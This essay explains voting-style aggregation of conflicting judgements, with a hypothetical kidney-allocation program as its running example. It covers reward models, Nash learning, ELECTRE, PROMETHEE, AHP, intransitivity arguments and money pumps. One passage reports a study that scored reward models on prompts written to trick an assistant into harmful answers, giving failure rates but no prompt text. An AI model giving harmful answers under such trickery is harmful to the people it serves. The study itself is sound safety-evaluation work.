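MacAskill gives each option a size and counts the total size of the options it beats. If A, B and C each have a size of one third, the two versions of treating C have a size of one sixth each. A then scores 0.47 and B 0.43, so A wins again. This works here because morning and afternoon are obviously two versions of one choice. In other cases, the agent has to decide how large each option is, and may find no guidance in the theories. For example, counting the transfer of a kidney to another hospital as one option, rather than as one option for each hospital, could change who gets the kidney.

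### Reward models as elections

Reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting how people would judge them, also combine the views of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the usual training method ranks answers by Borda count when people disagree. They assume unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

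An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, expressed on a different scale. The Bradley–Terry model in the kidney exchange study also ranked patient profiles by this share. In the best-fitting model, each option's predicted share of wins, added up over all its rivals, equals its actual share. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score. With the nine doctors, B wins 61% of comparisons, while A and C win 44% each. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore rank B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

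Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. For poorer students, whether they can afford to go may depend on this information. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so training favours leaving it out.

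More data would not solve this, because pooled choices do not show how strong people's preferences are on average. A different rule could give more weight to people with strong preferences, but the researchers warn that this might be dangerous if the strongest preferences are extreme ones. They also point out that Borda gives raters a reason to lie. A rater who wants B to win and sees A as the main rival can choose C over A despite preferring A.

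Some researchers propose training a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the raters disagreed or followed different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others judged how harmless they were. Using prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, the researchers counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

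| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range nearly halved the failures compared with a single score trained on the same data, and reduced accuracy only slightly. The method favours answers that nobody rates very badly. That suits a safety rule, but in the kidney program it could pass over a patient with strong support because a few doctors objected.

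### Nash learning and the unbeaten lottery

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer each. Because this model does not score each answer separately, it can represent a cycle of preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual approach's inability to represent such cycles as a decisive disadvantage.

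Developers then train the assistant to choose its answers with probabilities that no other set of probabilities beats. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a game in which two players each propose an answer and try to have theirs preferred. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a theorem by von Neumann guarantees that each has a strategy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. When both use such a strategy, neither can gain by changing it, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

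This is the unbeaten lottery again, which for the three doctors picks each patient a third of the time. Other lotteries lose. For example, if the program picks A half the time and B and C a quarter each, always picking C would beat it, because C is preferred to A two-thirds of the time and A comes up often. Counting a draw between C and C as half a win, C's chance of winning is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/2, or 54%. Against a lottery that gives each patient an equal chance, always picking A, B or C wins exactly 50% of the time.

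In practice, developers also penalise the assistant for moving far from its original behaviour. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game a single solution, but only for the game that includes the penalty. The trained assistant may therefore use probabilities that would lose to a different set of probabilities if only people's preferences counted.

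A lottery has some appeal when three patients have equally good claims and only one can have the kidney. It is harder to accept for a question that ought to have a consistent answer, such as whether the program may consider a patient's drinking. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities. If 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, that answer beats the alternative, and the unbeaten lottery picks it every time. Random dictatorship would mention the grant 20% of the time. Nash learning is useful when majorities form a cycle, so its advantage depends on how common cycles are.

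### How often cycles arise

If three judges each choose one of the six possible rankings of three patients at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Longer lists contain many more sets of three, so a cycle becomes more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three judges, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that the judges' rankings come from a standard random model in which every answer has its own hidden score.

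If one patient beats every other by majority, the hospital can still give that patient the kidney even if patients further down the list form a cycle. The proof describes simulated judges, and real panels could agree more or less than those judges do.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in real data, but it treated performance measures as the voters. The researchers ranked language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They checked every set of three measures for each subject and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57. Because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count, this does not mean that 89% of comparisons are circular. The finding is more relevant to a program that combines several criteria than to one that combines several people's rankings.

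Pooling a single language model's repeated answers can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as the result of mixing several transitive orders, much like the rankings of the three doctors.

None of this work measures how often majority judgments on moral cases form a cycle. A hospital could find out for its own doctors by asking all of them about the same pairs and counting the majorities before fitting any model. The Moral Machine data are less suited to this count because the website generated its dilemmas at random, so few visitors are likely to have judged the same pair.

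## Comparing options criterion by criterion

A program can compare two options on each criterion separately, then combine the results into an overall verdict, much as an election combines votes. For two patients, the criteria might be life-years, waiting time and dependants. Specialists in operational research, the mathematical study of planning decisions, have developed these methods since the 1960s for problems such as launching products and choosing sites for waste plants.

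### Dominance and strict priority

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Patient C dominates the earlier patient D (one life-year, three years of waiting, two dependants) because C does better on all three criteria. The program can rule out D without weighting the criteria, but it still relies on the judgement that these are the right criteria and that more of each is better. For example, someone who thinks dependants should not count would give C no credit for having a third.

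Dominance settles few cases, and it doesn't settle the choice between any two of A, B and C. If the criteria are unrelated and ties are rare, one patient dominates the other in a quarter of pairs when there are three criteria, but in only about one pair in 500 when there are ten.

A *strict priority rule*, also called a lexicographic rule, settles almost every comparison. It ranks patients by the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties on the first, and so on. With life-years first, A gets the kidney. But suppose patient F would gain 12 life-years and one week, joined the list today and has no dependants. F would rank above A, even if A had waited twenty years and had five dependants. If doctors estimate life-years to the week, the other criteria hardly ever matter. Strict priority makes more sense for a requirement that should override everything else, such as the patient's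 consent.

The hospital could ignore small differences on the first criterion, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose the program treats two patients as tied on life-years if their gains differ by no more than a year and a half, and then picks whoever has waited longer. Three patients would gain 12, 11 and 10 life-years and have waited one, two and three years. The second beats the first on waiting, the third beats the second on waiting, and the first beats the third on life-years.

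### Concordance and veto in ELECTRE

Bernard Roy (1968), in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples*, described a method between these two extremes. Roy worked for a French consultancy and wanted to help companies choose new products. One list of considerations for such choices had 49 entries, from export prospects to waste, so dominance was of little use. He called his method ELECTRE, now known as ELECTRE I because several other ELECTRE methods followed.

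The method first measures how strongly the criteria support the claim that one option is at least as good as another. This measure, *concordance*, is the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria on which the claim is true. If concordance reaches a chosen threshold, and no criterion counts too strongly against the claim, the first option *outranks* the second. With weights of 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependants, and a threshold of 0.6, the kidney patients compare as follows.

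| Claim | Criteria in favour | Concordance | Reaches 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | Life-years, dependants | 0.7 | Yes |
| B is at least as good as A | Waiting | 0.3 | No |
| B is at least as good as C | Life-years, waiting | 0.8 | Yes |
| C is at least as good as B | Dependants | 0.2 | No |
| A is at least as good as C | Life-years | 0.5 | No |
| C is at least as good as A | Waiting, dependants | 0.5 | No |

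A outranks B and B outranks C, but neither A nor C outranks the other. Outranking is therefore not transitive.

The program then looks for a set of options to select, which mathematicians call the *kernel*. No selected option may outrank another, and at least one selected option must outrank each rejected option. Here the kernel is A and C. B is rejected because A outranks B, and C is selected because only B outranks C.

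Roy's reason for rejecting B is that we may discard an option if we keep another that outranks it. But if the ethics committee then studies A and C and chooses C, A is no longer a candidate and this reason no longer applies. The kidney goes to a patient whom B outranks. Roy meant the selected set as a shortlist for closer study, so a committee could bring B back, but a program that picked automatically from the shortlist would not.

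Outranking can also produce cycles. With equal weights, A, B and C form the same cycle as the three doctors' majorities. A graph with a cycle may have no kernel, or several, so Roy treats the options in the cycle as a single option until somebody chooses between them. He expected cycles to be rare.

The second test, *discordance*, uses the criteria that count against a claim. Roy takes the largest gap on any of them and divides it by the largest possible gap on any scale. The hospital therefore has to compare gaps on different criteria and decide, for example, whether four years of waiting is a bigger gap than three life-years. This means the original method does not entirely avoid a common scale. A later version sets a separate limit, or *veto threshold*, for each criterion in its own units.

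Suppose the hospital decides that one patient cannot outrank another who has waited at least four years longer. B has waited exactly four years longer than A, so A no longer outranks B. B still outranks C, and the selected set becomes A and B.

### What the thresholds decide

The patients and weights are the same in every row of this table.

| Concordance needed | Veto on waiting | Outranking | Selected |
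|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | A over B, B over C, A and C over each other | All three, merged |
| 0.6 | None | A over B, B over C | A and C |
| 0.6 | 4 years | B over C | A and B |
| 0.6 | 5 years | A over B, B over C | A and C |
| 0.75 | None | B over C | A and B |
| 0.85 | None | None | A, B and C |

The choice between a four-year and a five-year veto determines whether C or B stays in contention. The veto spares the hospital from stating an exchange rate between life-years and waiting, but it is just as much a moral judgement, and more rigid than an exchange rate would be. Under a four-year veto, A could gain fifty years of life and still not outrank B, yet the veto would not apply if B had waited one day less.

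Concordance has the opposite fault, because it ignores how large a difference is. A would gain three more years than B, but concordance would still be 0.7 if the difference were a single week.

*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), a review that Roy co-wrote, compares the weights to voting power. The weights do not depend on whether the hospital counts in years or months, which avoids the problem of choosing a scale. The review also argues that an analyst and a decision maker construct the weights and veto thresholds together, and that these have no "true value" in the decision maker's mind. If that is right, a survey of doctors could not discover the correct veto threshold, and the hospital would have to choose one and defend it.

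Roy suggests loosening the thresholds if too many options remain. That is reasonable for a shortlist of products, but for patients it would make the importance of waiting time depend on how short a list is wanted. Loosening can also fail to shorten the list, since lowering the concordance threshold to 0.5 merges all three patients into one group.

Later versions of ELECTRE partly account for the size of differences. A difference below an *indifference threshold* does not count, one above a *preference threshold* counts in full, and one in between counts in part. Figueira and colleagues illustrate the effect with two options scored from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted criteria.

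| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option has the higher average because three small leads make up for a large shortfall. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, that change does not affect concordance, which is 0.75 for the first option against the second and 0.9 for the second against the first. A veto threshold of 3 prevents the first option from outranking the second, because the first is 3.1 behind on the fourth criterion.

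The kidney program is not an ideal case for ELECTRE. Figueira and colleagues consider the methods better suited to problems with more than five criteria. They also suggest other methods when every criterion is a quantity, unless the decision maker wants to limit how far a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, as a hospital might well want to do.

### Net flows in PROMETHEE

ELECTRE I produces a shortlist, whereas PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods, can produce a full ranking. Brans and Vincke (1985), in *A Preference Ranking Organisation Method*, wanted PROMETHEE to be as easy as possible for decision makers to understand.

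For each criterion, the hospital chooses a *preference function*, P, which turns the difference between two patients into a number from 0 to 1. The simplest function gives 1 for any lead, however small. The strength of the case for a over b is the weighted sum

π(a, b) = Σ w × P(a's value − b's value)

where w is the weight of each criterion. A patient's *net flow* is the average, over all the other patients, of the case for that patient minus the case against:

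φ(a) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ [π(a, b) − π(b, a)]

Here n is the number of patients. With the simplest preference function, the case for A over B is 0.7 and the case for B over A is 0.3, so A's margin over B is 0.4. A and C are level at 0.5 each. A's net flow is therefore (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, B's is (−0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.1, and C's is (−0.6 + 0)/2 = −0.3, so A ranks first. This calculation is a Borda count in which the weighted criteria are the voters.

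Now suppose the hospital keeps the same weights but ignores life-year differences of three years or less. A's lead over B and B's lead over C on that criterion no longer count, although A's six-year lead over C still does. B's net flow remains 0.1, but A and C both have −0.05, so B comes first.

Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, show how much the choice of preference functions can change a ranking. They reanalysed a ranking of five cities on five criteria in which Hong Kong came first. With the preference functions fixed, the weights had to change by a total of 41.55 percentage points to put Atlanta first. When the preference functions could vary, any of the five cities could be put first without changing the weights. They describe this as a best case, because it allows functions that perhaps nobody would want to defend. Still, a hospital that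 published its weights but not its preference functions would leave out part of its policy.

Flachs and De Smet also use the method to look for compromises between people, by calculating how far each person's weights and preference functions would have to change to put a given city first. In an example with three people, Stockholm needed a total change of only 0.027, all from one person. Hong Kong needed less total change than Atlanta (2.2 against 2.34), but one person would have had to make 1.9 of it, while the largest individual change for Atlanta was 0.94. A panel of doctors could use such figures to see whose views a proposed compromise would override.

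PROMETHEE II, the ranking by net flow, is complete because every patient gets a number. PROMETHEE I ranks the patients twice, once by the case for each and once by the case against. *PROMETHEE is Not Quadratic* (2016) explains that PROMETHEE I places one option above another only where the two rankings agree. When the hospital ignores small life-year differences, the average case for B is 0.30 and the average case against is 0.20. A and C each average 0.35 for and 0.40 against. B has the weakest case for treatment and the weakest case against, so PROMETHEE I leaves B unranked against the others. PROMETHEE II hides this conflict by subtracting the average case against from the average case for.

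### Ratio judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

All these methods need weights, and the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) derives them from comparisons. In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Thomas Saaty (1999) bases the method on ratio judgements, in which a judge says how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if life-years are twice as important as waiting, waiting is half as important.

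Suppose a doctor says that life-years are twice as important as waiting, waiting is twice as important as dependants, and life-years are twice as important as dependants. The first two answers imply that life-years should be four times as important as dependants, not twice. The AHP finds a compromise by arranging the answers in a table and calculating its principal eigenvector, the list of weights that, when multiplied by the table, gives the same list scaled up by a constant, λ. With three criteria, a shortcut is to calculate each weight by multiplying the three numbers in its row and taking the cube root.

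| | Life-years | Waiting | Dependants | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| Waiting | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Dependants | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of criteria, n = 3. Here it is 3.054. The *consistency index* is (λ − n)/(n − 1), which is 0.027. Dividing this by the average index for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives a *consistency ratio* of 0.05. The usual limit is 0.1, so the program accepts the weights.

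If the doctor had instead said that dependants are twice as important as life-years, the answers would form a cycle. The three weights would then be equal, as Bradley–Terry scores would be. But the consistency ratio would be 0.43, so the program would prompt the doctor to reconsider. The ratio detects contradictions but not indefensible priorities. The question "how many times more important is waiting?" also has the same problem as the bare weights discussed earlier, because it leaves the amount of waiting unspecified.

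The AHP usually also compares the patients on each criterion by ratios, then multiplies the results by the criterion weights and adds them up for each patient. Used this way, it is a scoring method whose scores come from comparisons.

### Rank reversals

A *rank reversal* occurs when the order of two options changes because of another option. It can happen with all three methods, even though each starts by comparing options in pairs.

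| Method | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRE I, threshold 0.6, no veto | A and C selected, B rejected | A withdraws | B selected, C rejected |
| PROMETHEE II, simplest preference function | A first (0.20), B second (0.10) | D joins | B first (0.27), A second (0.20) |
| AHP, original version | B first (0.350), A second (0.339) | A patient identical to B joins | A first (0.257), B second (0.254) |

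In the ELECTRE case, C was selected only because A had removed B. In the PROMETHEE case, A still beats B directly by 0.7 to 0.3, but B beats D by a wider margin than A does, which raises B's average. The AHP example uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and assumes that the judge's ratios match the patients' figures. The original AHP gives each patient a share of the total on each criterion. A second patient like B adds more to the total for waiting, B's main advantage, than to the total for dependants, so that advantage counts for less.

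Some reversals of this kind may be reasonable when rarity matters, as when a collector values a painting less after finding another like it. But a patient's claim to a kidney does not weaken because someone in the same situation joins the queue.

Wang and Triantaphyllou's *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (2008) looked for reversals in two later versions that produce rankings, ELECTRE II and III. One case was a real decision about where to build a wastewater treatment plant for Galway, Ireland. ELECTRE II ranked five sites on seven criteria and put site 2 first and site 5 second. Wang and Triantaphyllou then lowered every score of site 3, which had come third, by one point. Sites 2 and 5 now tied for first, although the direct comparison between them had not changed. In another case, ELECTRE III compared eleven strategies for burning waste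 in eastern Switzerland and left two of them incomparable at the top. When they made one of the other strategies worse, only one of the two stayed at the top.

They mainly blame the step that turns pairwise results into a ranking. ELECTRE II and III build one ranking from the top down and another from the bottom up, then combine them. An option's position depends on how it compares with all the others, so making one option worse can change the positions of the rest.

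The researchers tested ten published applications. In six, making a losing option worse changed the best option, at least in part. In nine, the verdicts on separate pairs were not transitive. The researchers tried only randomly chosen changes, so the other four applications might also have failed under a different change. In simulations, reversals became more common as the number of options grew. The applications concerned matters such as waste, water, transport and power. None concerned health, although Flachs and De Smet cite a 2010 review that lists health care among the uses of PROMETHEE. These cases show how the methods behave, but not whether doctors or patients would accept the results.

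Figueira and colleagues accept that reversals happen but deny that they discredit ELECTRE. They see a reversal as a sign that the comparison between two options is fragile, perhaps because it depends on thresholds that could reasonably have been different. A stable result may still be unsound, since a weighted sum can be stable while treating numbers as more meaningful than they are. They also reject the idea that the method has a true ranking to discover. On intransitivity, they compare criteria to voters and cite a calculation that Condorcet's paradox occurs half the time with 25 voters and 11 candidates. This is hard to reconcile with Roy's earlier expectation that cycles would be rare.

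The defence works best when an analyst discusses the results with a committee, which can treat a reversal as a reason to look again, and is weaker for a program that acts on the first answer. Figueira and colleagues add that many real decisions involve a small, fixed set of options, so reversals cannot occur, but a kidney waiting list changes constantly. A hospital could have the program repeat each calculation, leaving out one patient at a time, and refer the case to a doctor if the order of the remaining patients changes.

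Other methods avoid reversals but have other drawbacks. A multiplicative version of the AHP passed all of Wang and Triantaphyllou's tests. It raises the ratio between two patients on each criterion to the power of that criterion's weight and multiplies the results. For A against B, this gives (12/9)^0.5 × (2/6)^0.3 × (2/1)^0.2 = 0.95, so B stays ahead whoever else is on the list. But the method cannot handle zeros, because a patient without dependants would score zero whatever their other figures were.

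The versions of ELECTRE that sort options into categories compare each patient with fixed standards, such as a minimum profile for high priority, so a patient's category also does not depend on the rest of the list. However, several patients may fall into the highest category when only one kidney is available.

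## When one evaluator's comparisons run in a circle

The cycles described so far came from counting voters or criteria. A single judge who compares patients as a whole can also produce a cycle, and some philosophers think this is not always a mistake. If they are right, a program that removes every cycle from its data may discard some correct moral judgements.

### The spectrum argument

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use an example about pain to argue that "better than" is not transitive. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out their argument as three claims:

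- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- Unpleasant experiences form a spectrum, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- Very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Suppose ten patients need a kidney and differ only in the pain they would suffer without one. Patient 1 would have a month of pain at level 10, the worst on a ten-point scale. Each later patient's pain would be one level milder than the previous patient's but last twice as long. Patient 10 would have a faint itch, at level 1, for 512 months, or almost 43 years.

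A judge compares neighbouring patients and asks whose suffering would be worse. Two months at level 9 seem worse than one month at level 10, four months at level 8 seem worse than two at level 9, and so on down the list. If "worse" is transitive, these nine judgements imply that patient 10's itch is worse than patient 1's agony. Most people would say the opposite, and adding that judgement to the other nine completes a cycle. (To break transitivity, it is enough to deny that the itch is worse. The cycle also requires the agony to be worse.)

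No set of scores can match all ten judgements, because the scores would have to rise at every step and still finish lower than they started. The last two columns of the table show two attempts at scoring.

| Patient | Pain level | Months | Level × months | Level cubed × months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 1,458 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 56 | 2,744 |
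| 5 | 6 | 16 | 96 | 3,456 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 160 | 4,000 |
| 7 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 3 | 128 | 384 | 3,456 |
| 9 | 2 | 256 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 |

Multiplying pain level by months matches almost every step but makes the itch 51 times as bad as the agony. Cubing the level makes the agony worse than the itch but contradicts the last three steps. The kidney then goes to patient 7, who would otherwise have over five years of pain at level 4.

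### Temkin's explanation and Broome's reply

According to Temkin, the cycle arises because different factors matter in different comparisons. Neighbouring patients have pains of similar intensity, so which is worse depends on duration. Patients 1 and 10 have such different pains that duration hardly counts. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) contrasts two views of how good an outcome is. On the *Internal Aspects View*, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. Each patient's suffering then has a fixed degree of badness, and transitivity follows. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the factors that matter, or their importance, can depend on the alternative, so transitivity may fail.

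The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", as it is of other comparatives such as "taller". It makes no sense to say that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Ann. On this view, the judge's ten statements cannot all be true, even if each one seems convincing.

If Broome is right about the word "better", the judge must withdraw at least one statement, but the word's meaning doesn't indicate which. Someone who shares Temkin's intuitions could also stop using the word and say that the hospital has more reason to help patient 2 than patient 1, patient 3 than patient 2, and so on around the cycle. The hospital would still have to choose a patient. Broome's argument therefore gives a designer a reason to look for an error in the cycle but doesn't help find it.

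*In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) argues that we can resist Temkin's case and keep the view that an outcome's goodness depends on its own features. It suggests that his arguments may instead lead us to doubt moral realism, the position that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. In that case, the cycle would reflect our moral attitudes, which need not be consistent.

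Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues against the spectrum cases without relying on the meaning of comparatives. Suppose each of the ten patients also has the same period of great happiness, enough to outweigh decades of itching but not a month of agony. Patient 10's experience is then good overall, and patient 1's is not. Somewhere between them, a patient whose experience is not good must come just before one whose experience is good. But if adding the same happiness leaves the earlier judgements unchanged, the good experience would be worse than the one that is not good, which Nebel considers impossible.

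This argument does not assume transitivity, so it should trouble people Broome has not convinced. A defender of the Essentially Comparative View could say that the happiness changes which factors matter. That is hard to believe when both patients have exactly the same happiness.

### Which step might be wrong

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve, in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, argue that the three claims do not entail that transitivity fails. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he must always cover some remaining distance first. "A little less intense" could likewise mean a smaller drop at each step. If each step halved the distance to level 5, the pain would fall from 10 to 7.5, 6.25 and 5.6, and would never reach a mild itch. The example of the ten patients avoids this problem because the pain drops a whole level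 at each step. But these larger drops make it easier to deny that the longer, milder pain is always worse.

The first claim lets the milder pain last as long as we like. If no amount of itching is as bad as a month of agony, a critic who denies one of the steps must accept the surprising result that, at some point on the scale, a slightly milder pain would not be worse even if it lasted a million years. The cubed score avoids this result only by contradicting the third claim, because an itch lasting more than 1,000 months, or 83 years, would score higher than the month of agony. The third claim may be the better one to give up, since few people have a clear idea of what such a long period of discomfort would be like.

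Vagueness may explain why nobody can point to the false step. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it does not follow that a person with a full head of hair is bald. "Worse" may have similar borderline cases. Each step would then look acceptable, even though the nine steps and the final comparison could not all be true.

Another explanation is psychological. Voorhoeve's *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes the cycle partly to similarity-based decision-making, a mental shortcut in which people ignore a feature on which two options are nearly alike and decide by the other. Neighbouring patients have similar levels of pain, so people look only at duration. Patients 1 and 10 differ greatly on both, so people cannot take this shortcut when comparing them.

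Voorhoeve and Temkin describe almost the same pattern, in which the factor that decides a comparison changes with the pair being compared. Temkin considers this reasonable, while Voorhoeve explains it as a shortcut. Such shortcuts mislead people in other cases, which supports Voorhoeve's explanation but does not prove that every judgement that fits the pattern is wrong.

Robin Hanson's blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that we should treat apparent moral cycles as errors even if some real ones exist. If one person in a million who looks at the clouds reports an alien spaceship, but only one in a billion really sees one, then at most one report in a thousand is correct, and no single report is good evidence. Hanson thinks our moral perception is similarly noisy and would produce about as many cycles as we find even if moral truth contained none. He cites no study for this. The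 argument suits a doctor who gives three hurried, inconsistent answers. It works less well for the spectrum cases, because random error can't fully explain why many people give the same answers for the same reasons.

### Money pumps

Whatever the truth about "better", a program that acts on a cycle can waste resources. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than at the start. Johan Gustafsson begins *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

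- A: full professor, $5,000
- B: associate professor, $5,500
- C: assistant professor, $6,000

The academic prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the preferred contract offers more prestige for slightly less money. But the academic prefers C to A because C pays much more. The dean first offers A, then charges $20 to change it to C, $20 to change C to B, and $20 to change B back to A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

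Circular comparisons can cause a loss even without money or an exploiter. Suppose a kidney program ranks patient A above B, B above C, and C above A, and each reassignment keeps the kidney in storage for two more hours. If the program moves the kidney from A to C, then to B, and back to A, patient A gets it six hours later and in worse condition.

A common objection is that an agent with foresight would not be exploited this way. If the academic knows all three offers in advance, they can work backwards. They would accept the last trade, from B to A, so accepting the trade from C to B means ending up with A and paying $60 in total. They would rather keep C and pay only $20. They therefore accept the first trade and refuse the second, which leaves them $20 poorer but with a contract they prefer to the original.

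Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks this pump but describes another, the *Upfront Money Pump*, that works against an agent with foresight. The agent again starts with A, and the offers end once it accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays $20 and keeps A | Moves to offer 2 |
| 2 | Swaps A for B, free of charge | Moves to offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps A for C, free of charge | Keeps A, free of charge |

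At offer 3, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between B and paying $20 for A. The agent prefers A even at that price, so it pays. It could have had A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small additional payments don't change its preferences, a longer series of offers can cost it over $1,000,000.

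An earlier money pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* also works against such an agent, because the exploiter keeps offering trades. But its backward reasoning requires the agent to trust that its later choices will be rational even after it has made an irrational one. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by designing the series so that any move the reasoning recommends ends it. The agent then needs to trust its later choices only as long as it has made no mistake.

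The agent might still avoid the loss by choosing a plan and sticking to it. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the standard pump treats each choice as the agent's last, and proposes considering the whole series at once. An agent could then plan to refuse all three offers and keep A. Gustafsson calls this the resolute approach and rejects it, but a designer can easily build a program that always follows its plan. At offer 3, however, that program must keep A even though it judges C better. It avoids the loss by not acting on its comparisons, so its designer needs some other basis for choosing the plan.

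Money pumps therefore give designers a reason not to let a program act on a cycle one comparison at a time. They don't prove that moral betterness is transitive, because a judgement can be true even if acting on it loses money. Also, a program that chooses once among three patients and never revisits the choice can't go round the cycle.

### How to test noisy answers for a ranking

People and language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so one circular set of answers proves little. Researchers instead look at how often an evaluator chooses each option in a pair. Wasson and colleagues use three tests, each of which describes a different way in which noisy answers could come from transitive preferences:

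- *Noisy single ranking* (the weak utility model): one ranking exists, and the evaluator follows it at least half the time on every pair.
- *Firm single ranking* (the high certainty model): the evaluator follows one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- *Mixture of rankings* (the general random utility model): the evaluator has several transitive rankings and uses a different one on different occasions.

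A mixture of rankings can look like a cycle for the same reason that the votes of three doctors can. If one doctor uses the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally often, they will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

A mixture has limits. If P(x over y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any mixture must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

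for every three options. The reason is that any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The doctor above is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The table applies the tests to four other doctors.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Noisy single ranking | Firm single ranking | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No: 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
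| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes: 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | No | No | No: 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 |

With more than five options, this inequality is no longer enough. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they listed all 5,040 possible rankings and had a computer check whether some weighted average of them gave the observed probabilities.

These tests separate changeable preferences from circular ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the mixture test on people with damage to part of the frontal lobe and found that their preferences were changeable but not circular. Simpler measures can confuse the two. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised that study for using an "index of intransitivity" without a model of how people choose,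 and reclassified its participants with two established tests.

### Evidence from people

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) applied the three tests to the moral choices of 28 people. Everyone's answers were consistent with both a noisy single ranking and a mixture. A model that allowed very little noise fitted badly, and a statistical comparison of the models favoured the mixture. People's moral preferences therefore appeared uncertain but transitive.

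Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 people a dilemma in which one country is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing civilians, which saves soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in 21 versions with different numbers. They answered all 21 twice, once with all the civilians and soldiers involved unwillingly, and once with either civilians who supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered.

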